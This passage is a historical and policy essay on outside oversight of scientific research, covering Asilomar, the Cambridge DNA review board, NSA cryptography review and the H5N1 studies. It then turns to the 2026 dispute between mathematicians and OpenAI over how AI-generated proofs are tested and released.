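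Berg had the final say over the guest list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, including 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. The journalists had to hold their stories until the meeting ended. The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns", but this mostly meant an evening panel of lawyers, who warned that the public would insist on a say and described the lawsuits that might follow an accident. Fredrickson thinks the warning made the scientists more determined to close ranks. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent a letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

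The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if researchers matched the precautions to the risk. These precautions included physical containment in better-sealed laboratories, which later federal rules ranked from P1 to P4, and biological containment, which meant using weakened microbes that would die if they escaped. Only four or five people raised their hands against the final statement, although one of them protested that he had not seen the wording. The participants did not discuss one section of the draft, which apparently dealt with how to check that laboratories complied, and the organisers dropped it from the published version.

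The scientists' statement bound nobody until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, used the government's funding to give it force. An NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The NIH issued fuller guidelines in June 1976.

Asilomar is probably the best evidence for Polanyi's view that scientists can govern themselves. The scientists there noticed the hazard before anyone else and stopped some of their own work before anyone was hurt. However, those who voted to resume the work also stood to benefit from it in their careers. James Watson, who had helped call for the pause, argued at Asilomar for ending it, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months.

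### A board of residents in Cambridge

The NIH guidelines came out just as Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind. The university had advertised a public meeting about it in February 1976 in the classified section of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the dispute from a newspaper article.

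The city council could not tell the NIH how to spend its money, but Massachusetts towns had long had the power to stop anything that might injure the health of their residents. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the experiments as a matter of public health in a crowded city instead of national research policy. Vellucci asked why Harvard wanted to do them in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and whether its waste would end up in the Charles River. At the first hearing, transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

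In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published at the time. Some later accounts say it lasted six months or covered all recombinant DNA work. The six-month figure may include extensions, since the council was still adding time in January 1977.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two kinds of panel. If he appointed supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. If he appointed biologists, he would struggle to find any without a settled opinion, because the dispute had started among biologists. So he chose residents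 from different occupations and neighbourhoods. They included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became the chair. One member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was sympathetic to Science for the People. Organisers of modern citizens' assemblies draw lots, but Sullivan picked the members himself, so they were not a representative sample.

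Sullivan asked the board only whether research in P3 laboratories might harm public health in Cambridge. He let it hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from other residents. The board worked rather like a jury. Its members met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, Cambridge Day, a local news site, reported in 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours.

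They decided unanimously that research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment must use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Universities would also have to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and, as far as the technology allowed, check whether the engineered bacteria had settled in their guts. Each university's safety committee would include a community member with no ties to the institution.

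The board left the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering aside as beyond its task, but it insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not stay within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also reported that, because its members came from varied backgrounds, the fear that universities would lose money or researchers never entered its deliberations. That claim may be slightly overstated, since Hayes defended the rule on weakened bacteria by saying that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher", in an interview quoted by Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*.

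The board's role was formally only advisory, and Vellucci tried to persuade the council to ignore its advice. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the board's recommendations while filing an affidavit to record his opposition. The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none on 7 February. It banned experiments that required more containment than a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria, and set up a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

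The residents therefore had much influence but no formal right to decide. They got it because an elected council with legal power wanted an answer and found theirs convincing. Scientists on both sides of the dispute respected their answer too. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement" even though it had decided against him. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule on bacteria was too strict for P3 work. Two professors are a small sample, but Wald's reaction is better evidence of descriptive legitimacy than Meselson's, because people usually find it easy to accept a procedure that gave them what they wanted.

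The ordinance hampered some research. Scheffler quotes a letter in which Baltimore, by then a Nobel prize-winner at MIT, complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, because he expected the city's rules to delay them. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis anywhere from recombinant DNA, and the NIH began to relax its own rules at the end of 1978. The board's extra precautions probably added little safety, but the board could not have known that in 1976. The scientists at Asilomar had also feared the experiments more than later evidence justified.

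### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Around the same time, mathematicians and engineers at American universities began to publish powerful new ways of encrypting messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was used to having the field nearly to itself. It feared that open research would show other governments how to improve their own codes or attack those of the United States.

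In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that papers at an upcoming symposium could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, and the agency's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would support them in any court case. The government then used patent law to keep an encryption device secret. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts how George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on the device and received an order threatening him with two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. The order gave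 no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978 after protests.

The NSA also put pressure on researchers less openly, through grants. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund research on codes. The National Science Foundation rejected this claim but later agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's award required him to show the foundation any results that might need to be classified and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT, where Rivest worked, refused those terms and negotiated different ones.

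The agency had less power over researchers who didn't need a grant. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes an internal 1978 Justice Department memorandum, which concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas. The memorandum was not binding, but it gave the agency a good reason to seek an agreement.

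At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. None represented people who would use encryption or depend on it. The group did not seek or obtain security clearances, so it could not properly judge the NSA's case for secrecy, which was partly why it rejected compulsory review.

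The group proposed a system in which authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would quickly return it with any requested changes and, as far as it could, the reasons for them. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could easily become compulsory.

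Wallerstein and Pierce give different impressions of how much researchers used the scheme. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers sent to the agency by 1982. The agency saw a security problem in two of them, and both cases were settled to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Pierce, quoting a 1982 book by the journalist James Bamford, wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Wallerstein's count is better evidence for the early period, and 46 papers was a large share for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. But MIT already routinely sent its papers to the agency, so some of the 46 might have arrived without the scheme.

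Both sources cover only a short period of the scheme, but they show why it was unlikely to last. Many researchers regarded it as censorship and could decline to take part. The agency was dissatisfied too, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published while its reviewers were still reading it, and Pierce reports that it threatened to enforce stricter laws instead. Wallerstein also thought the system depended on unusual conditions. The field consisted of a few dozen people, most of whom worked together, and the reviewing agency understood the subject at least as well as they did. Those conditions were already weakening as private money brought in more researchers. They seem very different from conditions in 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a month and labs found cryptographic weaknesses with internal models.

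### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people but spreads poorly among them. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

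The NIH had paid for both studies, and it consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research. That autumn the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that could help someone make the virus. The advice was not binding, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* explains, but the NIH agreed and the journals held the papers back.

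The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised papers, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. It also heard from influenza experts, health officials, journal editors and security specialists. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

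NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near future, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States withheld the data. The minority thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural one, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations. Specialists who had read the same paper therefore disagreed about what it showed, as well as about how much risk to accept.

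In explaining its reversal, the board said it had new evidence, but some of this was unpublished and some was classified, so the public could not tell how much the evidence, rather than international pressure, had changed members' minds. The board also found no good way to give sensitive details only to people who needed them, so it had to choose between publishing for everyone and withholding from nearly everyone.

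The board's most useful conclusion was that institutions should identify risks early in a project, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, the experiment is over and the virus exists. A new federal policy issued that week began to require this for federally funded research. In October 2014 the government went further and paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread between mammals, often called gain-of-function research. It asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Officials and experts ran the whole process, and the public had no part in the decisions.

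### How the DNA rules reached companies

Each dispute turned on something that researchers needed and somebody else could refuse.

| Dispute | What gave the rules force | Whom they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Federal research grants | Companies using their own money |
| Cambridge ordinance | The city's power to protect public health | Anyone outside the city limits |
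| Voluntary review of cryptography | Nothing, apart from the threat of stricter law | Any author who chose not to take part |
| H5N1 advice and funding pause | Federal grants and the cooperation of two journals | Laboratories with other funders |

The government could attach conditions to grants without passing a law, but this became much less useful once research became commercial. Congress never passed a law regulating private work on recombinant DNA. Scheffler estimates that commercial uses soon made up at least 95% of all uses of the technique, so rules that depended on grants would have left nearly all uses uncovered.

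Cambridge had a better starting point because its ordinance applied to all experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. But by 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to function legally, and the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978 while passing another. The problem was discovered only in 1980, when Biogen, a company founded by European and American scientists, asked about opening a laboratory in the city.

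The rules also assumed research in batches of less than ten litres, whereas a drug manufacturer might need thousands of litres. The council brought back the citizens' board to consider commercial production (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The board asked practical questions, including about the sewers. Many buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements, and nobody could say whether the laboratory would be connected to them. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it left the building. It also accepted health checks for staff, inspections and fees to pay for them, but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then shut down a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council settled for an annual inspection and passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci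 voting against it.

Biogen could have gone elsewhere, as one of its investors had suggested, but company documents that Scheffler found show that it stayed in Cambridge for two reasons. Its American advisers thought a laboratory had to be near MIT or Harvard, and the company preferred strict rules that the city had already fought over to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. The Genetics Institute, another new company, faced that uncertainty in Somerville, where no rules existed and some 200 people turned up to question its plans. Residents of a Boston neighbourhood also organised against it, and it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

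Companies in California could avoid rules more easily. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville because it expected Berkeley to regulate them. A city can set conditions only if it offers something companies can't get in a neighbouring city.

The rules did not prevent every mistake. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to sample water from the sewers. The city also became less strict. It had been losing factories for decades and wanted the tax revenue. According to the head of the Genetics Institute, Vellucci told him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company in Cambridge.

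About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, believes the rules helped attract them. Biogen's documents partly support this, but they also suggest the universities mattered more. The city's history is good evidence that strict local rules needn't drive an industry away, but it is weaker evidence that they attract one.

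### How far the cases apply to AI labs

Four disputes can't show how often any arrangement works. These four are famous and well documented, and all took place mainly in the United States. The list would leave out a dangerous project that researchers quietly dropped, or a local board whose failure was forgotten. The feared disaster did not happen in any of the four, so nobody knows whether the Cambridge board would have recognised a real hazard. Some of the evidence also comes from participants, such as Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines.

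Cambridge is a single case, but it counts against the general claims that laypeople can't follow a technical argument about safety and that they will ban whatever frightens them. However, Cambridge was an easy place to hold such an inquiry. Leading biologists on both sides lived nearby and were willing to testify, and many other scientists had worked with the same enzymes and bacteria and could check their claims. By contrast, hardly anyone outside an AI lab can check a claim about a model used only inside the lab.

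People in Cambridge also found out in time. Harvard needed permission to renovate a building, so it had to publish a notice, however discreet, and its professors were free to criticise the plan in public. An AI lab needs no permit to start using a new model internally, and employees who object usually owe it confidentiality. The Cambridge board took more than four months to reach its conclusions. Labs now train new models so quickly that a board taking that long might report on a model the lab had already replaced.

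The leading labs also differ in their funding. They rely on investors and customers, so they would lose little if the government refused them a research grant. Local governments have some power over labs because data centres need land, electricity and water. But a council that approves a data centre learns nothing about the models that will run in it, and a lab can run the same model in another state or country. A biologist in 1977 who wanted to work near colleagues at Harvard had much less choice about location.

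The Cambridge residents were also roughly the people most at risk, because the danger they feared would have come through their own sewers. No city's residents could represent everyone whom faster AI development might harm. Sullivan asked his board only whether certain experiments were safe enough for the city. None of the four disputes was mainly about which problems scientists should work on or who should be able to use a scarce new tool, so they offer little guidance on those two decisions, which labs now make.

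## How mathematicians sought a say over OpenAI's results in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians fell out with OpenAI, mainly over which problems to solve and how to publish the answers. They had less bargaining power than the people of Cambridge, because they had no city council behind them and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to work on a theorem. Even so, in less than four months they went from signing a statement to advising the company, and OpenAI took some of their advice.

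### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began to organise well before the quarrel. After a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, a working group of 16 researchers spent eight months drafting a statement on AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, by which time more than 150 professors had signed it. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, written by one of the drafters, soon reported more than 2,100 signatures, and the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,440. The International Mathematical Union, the only organisation that represents mathematicians from all countries, endorsed the declaration.

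The drafters worried first about reliability. AI models produce arguments that look like proofs but may contain hard-to-find errors, which leaves referees with more to check. Models also reuse ideas from published papers without citing them, and companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper that anyone could examine. The drafters also feared for the independence of mathematics, because universities are short of money and mathematicians may drift towards questions that suit AI or that a company will pay for. In the accompanying press release, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the IMA asked what happens when a proof comes from a proprietary model that academic researchers can't use. This was one concern among many in June, but the main one by the end of September.

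The drafters addressed recommendations to mathematicians, their societies, governments and the industry. They wanted mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. The Next Web reported that they told governments not to "believe the hype" and called for much more public oversight of AI companies, as well as public computing facilities as an alternative to the companies' systems. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* adds that independent funding could help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, said in The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* that the labs were in "a competition to the death" for investors. If Harris was right, the labs had little reason to follow voluntary advice that would slow their announcements.

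In early August 2026, OpenAI invited leading mathematicians to its San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for them to do once AI surpassed them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Daniel Litt said there was a chance human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

OpenAI's ten results that month raised one of the problems the drafters had described. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's initial statement that the main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a computer-checked proof and a narration of the model's thinking for every problem, but readers could not tell from these whose ideas the model had used.

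### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for determining, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, though the version without one is still open.

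Thousands of AI agents had worked on the proof in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit cites an estimate that the computing cost more than $10 million. The paper ran to 166 pages and contained little of the explanation that usually accompanies a discovery, as Hindustan Times reported in *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

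OpenAI started training the model only on 28 August. According to the company's write-up, its staff heard a rumour four days later that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set to work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they had seen rumours on the internet about Anthropic's models and "were curious if ours could do it too". Woit could trace the internet rumour only to 4 September, three days after OpenAI set to work.

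The rumour was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had spent about a year working on related equations in a personal collaboration, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Their approach extended the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their results in a hurry, hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the writing.

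The Straits Times reported that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem when word of his research spread and copying the unusual approach he and Alpöge had taken. But Buckmaster himself had said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was accusing nobody. OpenAI denied having any access to their work. By Buckmaster's account, the company offered either to publish a day after the pair or to have him write up its Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge. He declined both.

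The episode matters for the question of authority even if OpenAI's denial is true. Academics have always raced one another and argued about who told whom what, but no university department could put $10 million of computing into a problem within days of hearing that a colleague was close to solving it. A reader of Woit's post predicted that mathematicians would have to become as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years without telling most of his colleagues. That secrecy would damage the open exchange on which Polanyi's account of science depends, even though no single lab would have decided to damage it.

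Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper listed OpenAI as its author but acknowledged mathematicians and models working together. That description is fairer than saying a machine solved the problem alone, but it left open how much the people had contributed. Woit argued that mathematicians should demand a full account of such results, including the prompts, the training data and the dates. One of his readers objected that nobody asks this of people, who may simply have had an idea while taking out the bins, and that a proof a computer can check is more reproducible than most research. Woit replied that reproducibility wasn't the point, because mathematicians needed to know what the new tools could do and how people were using them.

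### The Fields medallists and their critics

On 11 September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, said it grew out of a week of discussion among them, and regretted that they had not had time to consult others as the Leiden drafters had. By late September the number of medallists had risen to 27, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had signed.

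The medallists argued that a famous problem is valuable mainly as a landmark. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A lab that treats the problem as a benchmark gets the answer and can skip everything else. The medallists warned that if labs do this faster and faster, they could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas, and that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

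In the declaration, the medallists wanted mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the matter urgently. They made no specific demands, and did not ask OpenAI to stop anything or to publish differently. This probably made it easier for thousands of people to sign, but it left OpenAI free to choose how to respond.

Other mathematicians' objections were quite different from The Economist's complaint about professional self-interest. Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, agreed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematics was in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve, citing his own attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. But he did not accept that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding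 because it helps them solve problems. Gowers counts himself among those whose attitude the declaration seemed to treat as wrong, and he thought mathematics had benefited from having both kinds.

Gowers also said that OpenAI had given him free use of its best public models, and early access to some of them, but had never paid him. He had not simply benefited from the company's progress, however. His research group in Cambridge had hoped to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of language models had removed one of the main reasons for its work.

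*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, contained two further objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thought that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and the proof that classifies the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done with a satellite receiver. The comparison fits mathematics used as a tool better than mathematics studied for its own sake, because sailors only needed to know where they were.

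M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, attacked the declaration for different reasons. Doğan answered "Well, of course" to the news that companies and mathematicians had different goals. Doğan argued that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so it was odd to blame machines for producing many. Doğan thought 25 Fields medallists could have used their fame to change how the profession hires and promotes people, and had wasted the chance.

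This is a good criticism of the profession but a weak defence of OpenAI. Universities that measured mathematics badly can stop, and stopping would be easier if a company were not producing hundreds of papers at a time. Gowers' objection is more damaging to the declaration's authority, because the medallists wrote as if mathematicians shared one purpose and Gowers, a fellow medallist, told them that many did not.

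### Nine advisers

OpenAI responded within ten days by approaching several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Melanie Matchett Wood, a professor at Harvard, said that they turned down the idea of a company board and organised independently. They invited others to join, and on 21 September nine mathematicians launched the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

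The members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Wood. Three of them (Gowers, Hairer and Witten) hold the Fields Medal, but only Hairer was among the 25 who first signed the medallists' declaration. Gowers had published his reasons for not signing four days before the group appeared.

According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but have no power to make decisions at any company. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only members take part in the group's conversations, that the institute provides their legal and technical help, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart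 from the obvious duties of confidentiality.

OpenAI accepted much of this. El Comercio reports that the group could offer unsolicited advice and comment on OpenAI's effect on mathematics, but would not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) lists the remaining subjects: how to review and share new results, academic standards, and how OpenAI's tools could support research and teaching.

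The exclusion had a sensible justification. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that she was "not expert enough" to comment on safeguards for the whole industry, and the same is probably true of most number theorists. But OpenAI did not announce another group to advise on pace. Its announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that the model's progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians, yet invited outsiders to discuss only what should happen to the results.

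### What the group asked for

AGMAI's first task was urgent because OpenAI had announced that its new model had solved more than 100 open problems but had not published the solutions. The group used a form on its website to ask mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September, eight days after the group launched, whereas the Leiden drafters had taken eight months.

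The replies are useful evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted, but not a survey of the profession. People chose whether to answer, and those who felt strongly were more likely to. The group wrote that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, which means that more people supported them than any alternative, but possibly fewer than half.

In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI first asked labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest of the document was advice for labs that continued anyway.

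The group wanted an AI-generated proof to go through the usual procedure of a preprint, journal submission and explanatory talks if a mathematician fully understood it and took responsibility for it. If nobody yet understood the proof, the group said the lab should have its models search the literature for earlier ideas and rewrite the proof as a readable paper. The lab should put these papers in a repository that no lab controls, describe how it got each result, and say how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It should also pay for mathematicians to understand the work but let existing nonprofit institutions choose the projects, because the group didn't want labs to direct how people came to understand the results, even when the labs had produced them.

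Each piece of advice addresses a complaint made in the previous months. Scientific American had found the missing citations in August, and Woit had asked for prompts and dates after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The advice on failures matters because a lab that publishes only its successes makes its model look better than it is.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI published its results, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, on 6 October, a week after the recommendations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* stated that the company had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its advice, so the release can be compared with the recommendations point by point.

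| What AGMAI asked | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended the tests and said they were important to continue | Not followed |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published them 15 days after announcing them | Followed |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases | Mostly put off |
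| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revising and citing papers, and kept looking for a community host | Partly followed |
| For each result, give the model, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Described an "internal frontier model", gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimated the computing used | Partly followed |
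| Check proofs formally as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more | Partly followed |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many the model failed to solve | Published figures on the number attempted | Partly followed |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with independent institutions choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to come | Promised in part |

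OpenAI might have done some of this anyway. In August it already published Lean proofs and narrations of the model's thinking for all ten of its results. Its October release was many times larger but again came with only ten summaries, which was arguably a step backwards.

OpenAI's disclosure of how many problems its model had attempted is a better sign of AGMAI's influence. In August OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. In October it reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 and fully or partly solved 372, or roughly one in eleven. Without the number of attempts, readers could easily have assumed the model solved whatever it was given. AGMAI had asked for this figure a week before OpenAI released it, though others had also asked for more openness, so AGMAI can't take all the credit.

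AGMAI had also urged labs not to use mathematical results to market their models. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI complied. The company reported that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. This comparison helps mathematicians who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro judge the effort involved, but it also advertises the product.

OpenAI mostly put off the laborious work, such as adding citations and explanations, which requires someone to go through each manuscript. About half of the manuscripts appeared before their proofs had been verified. AGMAI had anticipated the excuse that models weren't yet good enough at this work, and wrote that a lab must still do the best it can with the models it has. OpenAI could have spent another month on the papers, but that would have conflicted with AGMAI's request for speed. AGMAI didn't specify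 in its recommendations whether speed or more complete papers should come first.

The group addressed its advice to every lab. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November met the group's request for formal checking but not its request for a readable paper.

Jake Boggan had worked on and off for 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about graphs, when he found it as number 180 in OpenAI's list. Willison quotes his reaction. Boggan had enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on the problem, and he compared the news to hearing that a former girlfriend had died in a car crash. Better presentation would not have helped him, and only the request to stop the tests addresses a loss like his.

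### Should labs stop testing internal models on open problems?

OpenAI said it refused because it wants to give scientists the best possible tools. It said it was working to release the model and had to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop them. This argument has some merit, because a lab that never tested a model on hard problems wouldn't know what it was about to sell and would be slower to notice dangerous abilities.

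But a lab can measure a model without using up open problems. The First Proof tests, which Srivastava helped to run, used problems that mathematicians had already solved. However, experts have to supply the questions, each round had only ten, and solved problems can't show how far a model has gone beyond what people have solved. A lab might reasonably want some open problems as well.

A test does not seem to need 4,000 problems. With a random sample of 400, OpenAI could have estimated the model's success rate to within about three percentage points. The company could reply that it also wanted to advance mathematics, and that every extra problem solved is a gain. That aim is respectable, but it justifies doing mathematics at scale rather than evaluating a model. It also raises again the question of who should choose the problems, which OpenAI's answer did not address.

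The request would also achieve less than it seems to. Public models have recently lagged internal ones by months, so waiting for release would mostly delay the same results. Once the model was public, customers could work on the problems, and so could the lab, with far more computers. Boggan would still have lost Barnette's conjecture, but in the spring instead of the autumn. Mathematicians would gain a fairer start, because the specialists on a problem could try the new model on it at the same time as the lab, and they would be better placed to understand the results.

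Waiting would usually do little harm to mathematics, because few theorems in pure mathematics have an urgent use. OpenAI would lose more, including its head start and some of its headlines, and a rival that ignored the request might publish first. The Navier–Stokes episode began when OpenAI heard that a competitor might be ahead. A lab that promised to wait on its own would probably break that promise when it next heard such a rumour, so the request would have little chance unless at least the leading labs agreed to it.

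### Joining or refusing

The refusal gave a new argument to people who had thought it a mistake to advise OpenAI at all. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company. Hairer's colleague Jerome Buzzi made a milder version of the point under Hairer's post, arguing that the labs could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had been interested, and that mathematicians would do better to put their energy into organising themselves.

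Hairer had expected such reactions. He conceded that labs could ignore the group and would try to turn whatever it said to their advantage, with far larger publicity operations than mathematicians could put together. He joined because refusing seemed worse. Mathematicians had complained about how labs published their results, and they could hardly keep complaining if they would not say how to do it better. Refusing would also have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. And Hairer had signed a declaration calling on the companies to act, so he thought it would be hypocritical to avoid the first chance to talk to one.

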